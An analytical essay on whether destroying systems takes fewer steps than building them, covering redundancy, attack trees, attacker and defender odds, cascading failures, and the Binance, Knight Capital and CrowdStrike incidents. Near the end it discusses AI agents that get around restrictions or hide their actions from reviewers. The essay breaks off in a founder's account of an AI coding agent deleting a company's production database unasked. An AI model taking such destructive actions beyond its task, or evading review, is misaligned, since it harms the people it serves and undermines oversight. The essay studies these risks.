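Many things we care about have spare capacity of some kind. Bodies heal, and most people can live with one kidney. Organisations replace people who leave. Amazon had a copy of Grigorev's database. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and each turns up on 95% of days, independently of the others. The company would open about once in 20 billion trillion days if it needed all of them, but it would almost never have to close if any 900 were enough.

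The claim that removing *any* condition ends a complex state is false of most complex states, unless it covers only conditions that have no substitute. That restriction makes the claim true by definition and leaves open how many such conditions there are. A human body has some, which is why a single blow can kill. Persson and Savulescu (2024) write more cautiously in *On the prospects of longtermism* that damage to any part of a well-functioning system *may* cause the whole to break down.

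### What a killing takes away

Persson and Savulescu argue that killing would do more harm than rescue does good, even if saving a life were as easy as taking one. A killing by itself removes all the good in the victim's future, whereas a rescue secures only one of the countless conditions for such a future, so the rescuer can't take credit for all the good in it. They assume the life is worth living, and accept that the comparison reverses if it is not.

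Harris imagines a madman who can destroy the world instantly with a doomsday machine. He says someone else could save the world just as quickly by killing the madman. Persson and Savulescu agree about the speed. But they argue that the madman would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, which they call "Ultimate Harm", while killing him would protect the world only until the next threat, which could be another madman tomorrow or an asteroid. Harris writes that nobody can ensure safety, and Persson and Savulescu take this as a concession, because it is possible to ensure death.

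The two acts in Harris's example take one step each, a shot and a press of a button. The reply concerns the size of the harm, and it is hard to reconcile with a definition in the same article, under which benefiting people means making them better off than they would have been without the action. If a doctor saves a woman's life and she then lives forty good years, she is better off by forty years. A murderer who killed her that day instead would have deprived her of the same forty years. The chance that she would have died sooner of something else reduces the expected harm and the expected benefit equally. The killer makes the outcome certain while the rescuer leaves it open, but the expected amount of good at stake is the same.

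The 2024 article has a better argument for counting steps. Persson and Savulescu point out that a good life needs a continual supply of food, shelter and medicine, while a dead person stays dead without further effort. Upkeep adds steps for as long as the good is supposed to last. If something needs upkeep every day, and each day's upkeep has a 99.9% chance of succeeding, it has a 69% chance of surviving a year. But some benefits need far less upkeep. Whole populations no longer need to be vaccinated against smallpox, for example, because the virus no longer circulates.

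### Side-effects

In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, who believes that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. MacAskill is optimistic about that future partly because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu grant this but answer that people can do enormous harm as a means to something else, as a side effect or by mistake. If there are many more ways for things to go badly than well, they argue, unintended effects will probably make things worse.

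This applies directly to accidents, including those caused by an AI agent with no destructive aim. Harris had already objected that incompetence and stupidity, like wickedness, are dangerous. Persson and Savulescu agreed, but had concentrated on wickedness because they were arguing for moral enhancement.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made an earlier version of this general argument in *The Great Asymmetry* (1998), while defending science against the charge that it is destructive by nature. He began with the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, whom the French revolutionaries guillotined in 1794. The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange remarked that they had needed only an instant to cut off that head, and that France might not produce another like it in a century. Gould argued that nearly all complex systems can arise only one step at a time, but that destroying them can take a tiny fraction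 of that time.

Gould compares lengths of time, which are a poor guide to numbers of steps. He cites the fire that destroyed centuries of building in London, but a fire spreads without anyone's further help. He also cites the last moa, a flightless bird of New Zealand, which he says humans killed in a moment after millions of years of evolution. That death ended the species only because all the other moas were already dead. He suspects that Europe had twenty Hitlers a thousand years ago, who could do little with bows and battering rams. If so, later tyrants were so much more destructive because they could build on steps already taken. His figure of 10,000 small kindnesses for each act of cruelty is an illustration, not a measurement.

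People often explain this asymmetry by counting arrangements. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, and only one of them is the factory order. Shuffling a new pack will almost certainly destroy that order, and more shuffling will almost certainly never restore it. Even swapping two cards spoils the order, and there are 1,326 ways to do that.

A pack of cards is an extreme case because only one order counts as correct. A library still works if someone swaps two books on a shelf, and a program still runs if someone rewrites its comments. Even when only a tiny share of all possible arrangements work, most of those one small change away from a working arrangement may work too. For accidents, the share of small changes that are harmless matters more than the share of all arrangements that work. Duplicates and spare capacity make more small changes harmless, which is why random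 removals so rarely stop the duplicated machine.

The counting argument also assumes that changes are random, but most side-effects come from people or agents who know something about what they are doing. *The Wisdom of Nature*, an essay on human enhancement, observes that repairing a well-designed system that has broken seems much easier than improving one that works. Yet it also repeats a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900. If that is right, generations of trained people who wanted to help made things worse on balance, even though they were treating bodies that already had something wrong with them. Good intentions and partial knowledge may therefore not be enough to make side-effects harmless. AI agents often work on systems that are running properly, where there is more to lose.

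### Failing at random and failing on purpose

If 10 of an agent's 100 possible actions would break the system, an agent choosing at random has a 10% chance of breaking it with each choice. But an agent asked to free up storage will try far more deletions than a random one, so its chance of an accident depends on the task as well as the system. It may also know enough to avoid most of the ten bad actions. Counting the ways to fail can therefore overstate or understate the risk.

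Duplicate parts can hide the damage such an agent does. The machine made of pairs will usually still run after forty random removals, and its owner may see nothing wrong. But by then about one in fifty of the remaining parts has lost its partner, so each further removal is much more dangerous than the first. The duplicates keep protecting the machine only if someone checks for broken parts and replaces them.

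For an agent that wants to cause any kind of breakdown, the benefit of having ten bad actions available depends on whether it can recognize them. If it can't tell them apart from the other ninety, it will need about nine tries on average to hit one, provided it never repeats an action. If it can identify one by reading the system's documentation, it needs only one try, and the other nine don't make its task any quicker.

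The situation changes again for an agent that wants one particular failure. Suppose only one of the ten bad actions produces it, and any of the other nine would end the attempt. An agent that can't tell them apart will get the failure it wants only one time in ten, however many tries it has. A thief who wants a bank's software to send money to a certain account gains nothing by crashing it. Most of the ways the software can fail would get in the way of the theft.

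The thief's plan also depends on conditions that must all hold, so a long plan to steal is as fragile as a long plan to build. The thief can add backups too, such as a second stolen password or another way into the network, but each takes extra work to obtain and gives the bank something more to notice.

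## What attackers and defenders each have to get right

Computer security has two opposite sayings about attackers and defenders. According to the defender's dilemma, a defender must protect every point, while an attacker needs only one opening. According to the intruder's dilemma, an intruder must stay unnoticed at every stage, while the defender needs to notice only one sign. The first saying counts places to get in and the second counts stages to get through unnoticed, which is why the first seems to support the idea that destruction takes few steps and the second seems to contradict it.

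### The defender's dilemma

Microsoft Press published an early version of the saying in December 2002, in *Writing Secure Code*, a manual for programmers by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc. The table of contents, which O'Reilly reproduces, lists four principles. The first, and the only one about the number of openings, is that the defender must defend all points, while the attacker can choose the weakest. The others are that defenders can guard only against known attacks, must be vigilant all the time and have to play by the rules. In an IEEE review, also titled *Writing Secure Code*, the reviewer asked of the last principle, "what rules are those?"

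By 2015 the phrase was familiar enough for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, to title a report *The Defender's Dilemma*. For the report, Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) interviewed 18 chief information security officers, who felt that attackers had the advantage and would keep it. Defenders rarely leave a known security hole open for long, so a hacker's success often depends on finding one that nobody knows about or is watching.

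Yet the model in the same report doesn't let an attacker win by being right once. Libicki and colleagues divide many attacks into two stages. The attackers first get into an ordinary user's computer, and then use it to move through the network to their target. An organisation's external hardness *E* is its ability to prevent the first stage, and its internal hardness *I* is its ability to prevent the second. Both run from 0 to 1, so the chance of a successful attack is

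(1 − E) × (1 − I)

If an organisation has a 50% chance of keeping attackers out and an 80% chance of containing any who get in, the attackers succeed 10% of the time. A perfect defence at either stage would stop them. The attack has two steps in this example, though each stands for a great deal of work.

### Routes and steps in an attack tree

The difference between having many openings and needing few steps is easiest to see in an attack tree, a diagram that starts with an attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it. It belongs to a family of methods that, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), grew out of threat trees, in which analysts start from a feared event and work out its causes or consequences. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, uses the example of a safe. In outline, his tree looks roughly like this:

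- Open the safe (any one of these is enough)
  - Pick the lock
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install it badly, so that it is easy to open later
  - Learn the combination (any one of these is enough)
    - Find it written down
    - Threaten, blackmail or bribe the owner
    - Eavesdrop (both of these are necessary)
      - Listen to the owner's conversation
      - Get the owner to say the combination

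Most of the branches are alternatives, which Schneier calls OR nodes. Eavesdropping is an AND node, because the attacker must do both things below it. An analyst can assign a cost to each action at the ends of the branches and work upwards. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches.

In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the safe's owners paid that person more, a bribe might cost $80,000, but the cheapest such attack would rise only to $60,000, presumably because the attacker would hire thugs to make threats instead.

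The defender's dilemma is a claim about the OR nodes, where an attacker needs only one of several routes to work. A warehouse with twenty unlocked doors has twenty points to defend, and so does a vault that thieves could reach through twenty different tunnels, each taking a year to dig. The dilemma applies equally to both, so we can't use it to determine whether a break-in takes one step or thousands.

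Having a choice of routes can still make an attack much shorter, because attackers can avoid the hardest steps. Schneier makes this point about PGP, a program that encrypts email. Recording what the victim types is easier than breaking the encryption, and the longer keys that people worried about wouldn't prevent it. But an extra route shortens the attack only if it is shorter than the ones already available. If twenty tunnels into a vault would each take a year to dig, a twenty-first that also takes a year wouldn't get anyone in sooner.

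### The intruder's dilemma

Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, accepted that an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise an organisation, and that in most places an intruder with a foothold on one machine can quickly reach the rest. He added that the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to begin responding. Even one compromised computer offers many such signs, and discovery becomes more likely as the intrusion spreads. But he said this depends on how much of the network the security team can see, which the team often can't control because other departments own the computers.

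David Bianco, a security researcher, later attacked the older saying more directly. In *Five Lies and a Truth* (2021), he argues that the defender's dilemma covers only the initial point of entry. An attack continues long after that, and the attacker has to get all of it right, while defenders "only need to detect once". In *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, Bianco's stages after entry include exploring the network, securing a way to return and moving to other machines, all without setting off an alert.

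Zeltser's *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage* makes the same argument with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue begins with two stages of preparation before entry, followed by several more stages. Zeltser also repeats Bianco's observation that attackers usually have imperfect knowledge of the network, which should make them less likely to succeed at each step and easier to notice.

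### Both sayings in one formula

Suppose an attacker has *m* independent routes to a target. Each is a chain of *n* steps, and the attacker gets each step right with probability *p*. A single route works with probability p^n, as before, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p^n)^m

The defender's dilemma concerns the number of routes, *m*, and the intruder's dilemma concerns the number of steps in each route, *n*. If each step has a probability *p* of 0.8 of succeeding and each route has ten steps, a single route succeeds 11% of the time, but at least one of twenty succeeds 90% of the time. With 32 steps in each route, twenty routes give the attacker a chance of under 2%, and the attacker would need about 875 routes for a 50% chance.

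Now suppose that the defender has a probability *d* of noticing each step, and that being noticed ends the attempt. The chance of completing one route becomes

(p × (1 − d))^n

With *d* at 10%, the chance of success on a ten-step route falls from 11% to about 4%. The attacker's overall chance depends on whether being noticed closes only that route or all of them. In the table, an attacker has twenty routes and gets each step right 80% of the time. In the last column, the attacker tries the routes in turn, moving on after any unnoticed failure.

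| Steps in each route | Nobody notices anything | 10% chance of notice per step, which closes one route | 10% chance of notice per step, which closes every route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 88% |
| 10 | 90% | 53% | 10% |
| 32 | 1.6% | 0.05% | 0.008% |

When one detection closes every ten-step route, an attacker gains little from having twenty routes. The first five give the attacker a 9% chance of success, and an unlimited number would give only 10%, because the defender nearly always notices something before the attacker has tried all twenty.

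One-step routes give the defender far less opportunity to intervene. The 88% in the table is a little too low if the step is itself the harm, because noticing a deletion as it happens doesn't bring back the data. Counting only the notices that come in time raises the figure to about 98%.

### Why routes are not independent

The formula for several routes assumes that failing on one route doesn't make failing on the others more likely. In practice the same attacker usually tries all of them, and may lack a skill that every route requires. Routes also tend to share steps. Suppose there are twenty ways into a network, each taking two steps, but all lead to the same eight steps before the attacker can reach the payment system. If the attacker can try those eight steps only once, the chance of success is about 17%, compared with 90% for twenty separate ten-step routes. Nearly all the risk of failure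 comes from the shared steps, so a twenty-first way in would make almost no difference.

Defenders can deliberately make many routes into their systems pass through one point. Zeltser gives the example of single sign-on, which makes employees log in to all their online services through one provider. A company can then check every login there for odd behaviour. But someone who defeats the check may gain access to all of those services.

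One detection can close many routes because different routes can rely on the same malware, servers and stolen passwords. If a security team finds a piece of malware, it can search every computer for the same file, block the server that controls it and reset any passwords the attacker may have stolen. Bianco observes that a quick response to one indicator forces the attacker to spend effort replacing it. Staff who know about an attack will also look harder for the next one, which raises *d* for all later steps. The simple formula can't represent these connections. Some of the models in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* can, using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others.

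### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Most of what follows comes from Binance's investigation, which is still preliminary. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied any part in it.

The hackers spent five months gaining access, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In June, an engineer on the team that runs the wallets holding Binance's cryptocurrency clicked on a malicious search ad and downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the hackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did.

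*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the later stages. In September someone posing as a project director approached a second engineer through a genuine recruitment site. After gaining his trust, the hackers had him download a job "assignment" onto his work computer. It contained malware that his security software failed to detect. On 20 October they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two more employees. One was the engineer from June, whose machine held a token that let them deploy containers, which are ready-to-run software packages. Nine days later they used the token to run a malicious script against the service that approves wallet transactions. In four minutes they took 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP.

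The hackers needed more than one opening. The June infection produced only information, and the successful one in September gave them the computer of an engineer whose access did not lead directly to the money. They still had to reach the right colleagues, find the token and get the signing service to approve their transfers. Counting the theft as a single script would be misleading, as would counting only the last command in the loss of Grigorev's database.

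The defender's dilemma describes the entry stage better. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance had stopped 57 separate North Korean attempts during 2026. The thieves needed only one that it missed. The attempts included fake job offers, malicious browser extensions and malware disguised as programming tools. Other thieves have also tried several ways into one company. After thieves took $290 million from Drift, another cryptocurrency platform, earlier in the year, investigators found two possible entry points, The Record reports. One contributor may have copied a malicious code repository, and a trading company had urged another to install an app that may have been malicious.

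Binance's experience also counts against Bianco's version of the intruder's dilemma, because the company detected the attackers in time to act and still lost the money. In June it closed the route it had found, but the attackers returned to the same engineer through a colleague. On 29 October the first transfers, worth almost $400 million, alerted the company, but over nine-tenths of the total loss came after that. According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), the hackers had created authorisations that let them move money outside the normal withdrawal system. No single key could cancel these, so Binance had to work out how to revoke them while the theft continued. The last transfer went through almost four hours after the first.

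Bejtlich claimed only that one sign is enough to *begin* a response. In the formula, *d* should therefore be the chance that the defender notices a step and responds well and quickly enough to stop the attack. If only half of all detections led to such a response, the attacker with twenty ten-step routes would succeed about 25% of the time instead of 10%.

### When each saying holds

The defender's dilemma is close to right for an attacker who only wants to get in, because there are many short routes. It is also nearly right if the first computer the attacker reaches holds what they want or gives them control of everything else. The intruder's dilemma matters more the further the final objective is from the point of entry. The makers of Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, still had a great deal to do once it was inside the plant.

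The attacker's odds also depend on how likely each step is to be noticed. If that chance is 1% instead of 10%, the attacker with twenty ten-step routes succeeds 66% of the time, even when one detection closes them all. Many networks seem closer to the lower rate than defenders would like. Dropzone AI, a security company, cites figures for 2025 in which 48% of breach notifications came from outside the victim organization. The median time intruders spent inside a network before discovery had risen from 11 days to 14. These figures cover only breaches that were eventually discovered, and they come from a company with a product to sell, but they make it hard to believe that every stage carries a serious risk of detection.

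Speed can have the same effect as poor visibility. Bianco, in *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, warns that if AI lets attackers complete an entire attack in minutes, defenders can't rely on human analysts to detect and respond in time. This is a significant concession from the main critic of the defender's dilemma. A fast agent still has to get every step right, but its mistakes may matter less if it can try another route before anyone reads the first alert. Defenders can automate their responses too, so the advantage depends on which side is faster.

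The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on whether they need a particular target. A criminal who will rob any company can try 200 of them, and being noticed by one does little to alert the rest. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success, as on a single watched ten-step route, at least one will succeed more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who wants one particular company can't move on to others. Libicki and colleagues argue that many hackers will give up on a system that costs more to break into than it is worth, but that a system a determined state wants to enter has to be almost impenetrable to be secure.

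### An agent that already has access

Both sayings apply to an outsider who has to get in and stay hidden. An AI agent working inside a company already has access from its owner and usually doesn't try to hide what it does. In Libicki and colleagues' terms, external hardness no longer matters, and internal hardness matters only for actions beyond the agent's permissions. An agent with the right credentials starts with roughly the access the Binance hackers had after months of work.

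Security software looks for signs of an intruder, such as malware, logins from strange places and connections to unknown servers. An agent that deletes a database with its own valid password produces none of these. The deletion will appear in the logs alongside the deletions the owner wanted, and someone has to know the purpose of the task to tell them apart.

When harm takes several steps, the defender benefits from the agent not hiding what it does. A reviewer can read the agent's commands, and often its reasoning, and so has a chance to catch a mistake at each step. Bejtlich's security teams often couldn't watch computers that belonged to other departments, but a company can usually record everything its own agent does. If the harm takes only one command, a record is useful only afterwards, so the check has to come before the command runs.

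Once an agent tries to work around its restrictions, by getting a password it was not given or hiding its actions from reviewers, it has to complete the same kind of chain of steps as an intruder, and the intruder's dilemma applies to it. An attacker may also use an agent's valid access to one system to reach others, as when the Binance hackers used the company's internal AI tool to reach two more computers.

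Blocking ways to cause damage protects better against accidents than against attacks, and so does duplicating parts. If any one of twenty commands would destroy important data, and an agent is equally likely to run each by accident, blocking nineteen of them prevents 95% of the accidents. But it may hardly delay an attacker who can find the last one.

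## When one fault brings down a complex system

The calculations about duplicate parts mostly assumed that parts fail independently. In real systems one failure often causes others, so a small mistake can damage far more than the parts it breaks directly. If this happens easily, one wrong action by an AI agent may be enough to shut down a hospital or ruin a company.

### How a failure spreads

In *Accidents, Normal*, which summarizes his 1984 theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow attributes the danger to two properties. He calls a system complex if its parts can interact in ways that its designers did not foresee. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one stage can cause trouble in another that seems unrelated. He calls a system tightly coupled if its processes can't wait, must happen in a fixed order and leave little slack.

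Perrow expects systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear power plants, to have accidents sooner or later, however hard people try to prevent them. He calls these accidents "normal", although they are rare. A dam has only one of these properties, because it is tightly coupled but simple. A university is complex, but someone can stand in for an absent lecturer and a decision can wait or be reversed, so it is loosely coupled.

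His main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which was caused by a combination of four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Over half the reactor core melted.

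Perrow also lists shared components, like the power supply that can disable both parts of a pair, among the marks of a complex system.

Failures can also spread through load, because the parts that remain have to take over the work of the part that failed. Suppose *n* identical servers each run at a fraction *u* of their capacity, and one fails. If the others share its work equally, the load on each becomes

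u × n / (n − 1)

If one of five servers running at 70% of capacity fails and the other four split its work evenly, their load rises to 87.5%. At 85%, it would rise to 106%, and if overloaded servers shut down, all five would stop. One failure can stop the whole system this way only if each server's load is above 1 − 1/n of its capacity, where n is the number of servers. That limit is 80% for five servers and 99% for a hundred. But if all the failed server's work goes to a single neighbour, the limit is 50% for any number of servers, because the work can't reach the spare capacity on the others.

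### Layers of defence and hidden faults

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook argues that a single failure is not enough to cause a catastrophe. Because failures in transport, health care and power generation are so harmful, people protect these systems with backup equipment, training, procedures and the constant attention of staff. These defences stop most faults. A catastrophe happens only when several small failures coincide, all of them necessary. Cook therefore thinks it is a mistake to look for one root cause.

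The accidents Perrow calls "normal" need at least two failures, and he thinks it is "very hard to have a catastrophe" even after a serious accident. The gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was that deadly, because other conditions were missing, such as a large population nearby that had no warning. But Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, still argues for abandoning some systems, including existing nuclear plants, because their worst accident would be so terrible.

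Cook's other main claim is that complex systems always contain hidden faults and normally run while partly broken. Removing every fault would cost too much, and it is hard to tell before an accident which ones matter.

These hidden faults can make an ordinary mistake much more dangerous. Suppose a harmful command gets through only if four checks all fail, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, one harmful command in 10,000 gets through. If three of the checks have been broken for years without anyone noticing, one in ten gets through. The earlier faults are in effect steps toward the damage, though nobody meant to take them. The person or agent who gives the command may see no difference between the two situations.

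Cook gives no statistics, and his argument applies only to systems whose owners have had the money and reason to defend them. Grigorev's course platform had few defences between the agent and the database.

### Removing parts at random and on purpose

In 2000 the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, tested how the loss of parts affects networks of different shapes. They generated two kinds of network on a computer, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the random kind, every pair of nodes had the same chance of a link, so most nodes had around four. The other kind grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to attach to nodes that already had many links. This produces a "scale-free" network, in which most nodes have very few links and a small number of hubs have a great many. The share of nodes with *k* links is roughly

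P(k) = 2m² / k³

where *m* is the number of links that each new node brings, in this case two. By this formula about one node in a hundred has twenty links or more. In the random network, only about one in a hundred million would.

Albert and colleagues then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected. They measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes, which they called the diameter, and the size of the largest group of nodes still connected to each other. Removing 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random did not change the diameter, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. In the random network the order of removal made little difference, because no node was much better connected than the rest.

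They repeated the test on a sample of web pages and on a map of the Internet in which each node was a separately run network, such as an Internet provider's.

| Network | Nodes | Random removal | Share of best-connected nodes whose removal breaks it up | Number of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,000 | breaks up at about 28% | about 28% | 2,800 |
| Scale-free | 10,000 | shrinks slowly | 18% | 1,800 |
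| Internet map | 6,209 | large group survives | 3% | about 190 |
| Web sample | 325,729 | large group survives | 6.7% | about 22,000 |

Random removals do little damage to a scale-free network because they nearly always hit unimportant nodes. An attacker who knows where the hubs are needs far fewer removals, but the last column shows that the number is still large. Even on the Internet map, the attacker would have to remove about 190 nodes, each of which is an entire network with its own machines and staff. These figures contradict the common view that an attacker can destroy a scale-free network with a few well-chosen actions.

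The test also measures only whether a path exists and how long it is, not whether the remaining nodes can carry the extra load. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review of this research, acknowledges that a system's robustness nearly always depends on how it behaves over time as well as on its structure. A network could therefore fail well before it breaks into pieces.

### Robust yet fragile

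Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The “robust yet fragile” nature of the Internet*, argue that the real Internet has no highly connected hubs at its centre. A router, which passes data between networks, can handle only so much data per second, so the more connections it has, the less capacity it can give each one. Long-distance cables are also expensive, so companies combine their traffic onto a few fast links. So routers in the core have few connections, and those with many are at the edges, where they serve local users. If one of those fails, only its own users lose their connection.

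Abilene, an American academic network that published its full design, fitted this description. It joined routers in 11 cities in a sparse mesh with no hub. Doyle and colleagues compared two small model networks whose nodes had exactly the same numbers of links. One had its hubs in the centre, and the other imitated Abilene and could carry nearly 120 times as much traffic. They then removed up to about a fifth of the routers, choosing the most damaging one each time, and rerouted traffic within the remaining routers' capacity. The network with central hubs was fragile, but the Abilene-like one held up well and, even after substantial damage, carried more traffic than the other had when intact.

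This criticism concerns individual routers, whereas Albert and colleagues tested a map of separately run networks, so it doesn't overturn their calculation for that map. But it does show that an attacker can't find a system's critical parts just by counting connections, because two networks with the same counts can have different weak points.

Doyle and colleagues think the Internet's real fragility lies in its protocols, the shared rules by which machines exchange data. When a part "fails off", meaning it disappears, the protocols route traffic around it. The Internet is much more vulnerable to parts that "fail on", meaning they stay connected but do the wrong thing. Viruses, spam and floods of malicious traffic spread through the same mechanisms that make the network adaptable. An AI agent fails off if it crashes during a task, and fails on if it keeps sending valid commands for the wrong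 purpose.

Some companies deliberately cause failures in their own systems, which shows that the systems can tolerate missing parts. Netflix developed Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers in its live streaming service. Netflix could hardly keep doing this if losing one server usually interrupted people's films. The practice fits Cook's view that operators need experience of failure to keep a system safe. Kitchen Soap's blog post *How Complex Systems Fail* (2009) had already recommended Cook's paper as required reading for people who run large websites.

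Companies that switch off their own servers as a test have usually prepared for it, so their success is little evidence of how a small business with one database would fare. Such a test also covers only servers that stop running. The trading firm Knight Capital might well have passed one in 2012, when a fault in a server that was otherwise running normally cost it more than $460 million.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

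Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its programs, an order router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated what went wrong with it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied. They include at least seven earlier conditions:

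1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left it on the router's servers, where other code could still activate it.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not retest the function.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for the router that reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg.
4. A technician who was installing the new code missed one of the eight servers.
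5. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.
6. From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them.
7. No automatic control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, or stopped trading when the firm exceeded a capital limit.

Ordinary customer orders triggered the failure. Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight received opening-auction orders that carried the reused flag, and those that went to the eighth server activated Power Peg. The server then kept sending orders to the exchanges because it received no signal that the customers' orders were already complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of its own, which resulted in 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

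Knight's engineers made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so later orders activated Power Peg on those servers too. If someone had switched off the eighth server before the market opened, the other seven would probably have handled the orders.

Knight lost roughly $10 million per minute of trading. Stopping the router ended the bad orders but couldn't recover the money. The firm had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. It had serious capital problems afterwards, and eleven months later its parent company merged with another firm, GETCO. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the agency's charges.

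Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Cook warns against such narrow repairs, because hidden faults keep changing and exactly the same accident is unlikely to happen twice.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

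CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, looks for attacks on customers' computers. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash can stop the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a small configuration file for Windows computers, and those that received it began to crash.

The final action was a single step if we count releases. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists six findings about what came before it. A feature introduced that February was designed to receive 21 pieces of data, but Falcon supplied only 20, and no check compared the two numbers when engineers built the software. The program that read the configuration files also did not check that a 21st value existed before trying to read it. Tests of the feature missed the problem because the test files accepted anything in the 21st position,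 so Falcon never had to read that value. The July file required a particular value there, but a separate program for validating new files passed it because that program was designed on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21. CrowdStrike did not test the new file in Falcon before releasing it, and did not release it in stages.

None of these faults had caused visible trouble. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that four earlier files for the same feature had worked as expected. The company had tested full versions of Falcon by deliberately introducing faults, but configuration files went through a lighter process.

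CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), an average of about 1,800 per second. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that the outage disrupted one in four of the 500 largest American companies and cost the group $5.4 billion. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains that this figure covers only lost revenue and extra expenses, and excludes Microsoft. The total for all organisations must have been higher.

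Withdrawing the file did nothing for machines that had already crashed, so recovery took much longer than the withdrawal. Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. About 99% of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon were online again by 29 July, ten days later. Many organisations recovered sooner. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Among the hospital services with known recovery times, 58% were back within six hours, but 8% were out for more than two days.

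The affected computers made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they were concentrated in organisations that used Falcon, many of which ran critical services. A hospital's spare computers were no help if they had all received the same file. If the same number of computers had crashed at random, a typical organisation would have lost fewer than 1% of its computers and could have managed with the rest.

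### Bad luck and knowledge

Large, well-defended systems absorb most random errors. The few actions that do great damage have to hit particular points, which an accidental error does only by chance. This becomes more likely the more often people or AI agents change a system, since each change could trigger a hidden fault.

We can't tell from the two cases how likely that is. Perrow points out that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident but don't look for places where the same conditions did no harm. Many companies probably have old code on their servers and alerts that nobody reads. To estimate the danger of one more mistake, we would need to know how many of these companies made similar mistakes and lost nothing.

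A saboteur can't rely on bad luck and has to know where the faults are. To cause Knight's loss on purpose, an outsider would have had to discover a function that had been out of use for nine years, work out that an old change had broken it, and learn which server still had it. Nobody at Knight had put those facts together. A saboteur would more likely look for a component that many machines share, such as a system for distributing updates, and try to take control of it, which would require breaking in but not finding hidden faults.

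The house-of-cards argument also applies to the accidents. Each depended on several conditions, and removing any one of a number of them would have prevented it. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented Knight's loss. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of its customers' computers and watched the results, it might have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

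## Accidental deletions by AI agents

Some AI agents with permission to run commands on live systems have deleted data that nobody asked them to delete. The fullest accounts come from the victims, who often published them before anyone had investigated, so some details come from only one person. One widely reported case probably didn't involve an AI agent.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, recounts how an agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working through the programming tool Cursor. It had a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. By Crane's account, it then did three things:

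1. It ran into a credential that did not match, and chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.
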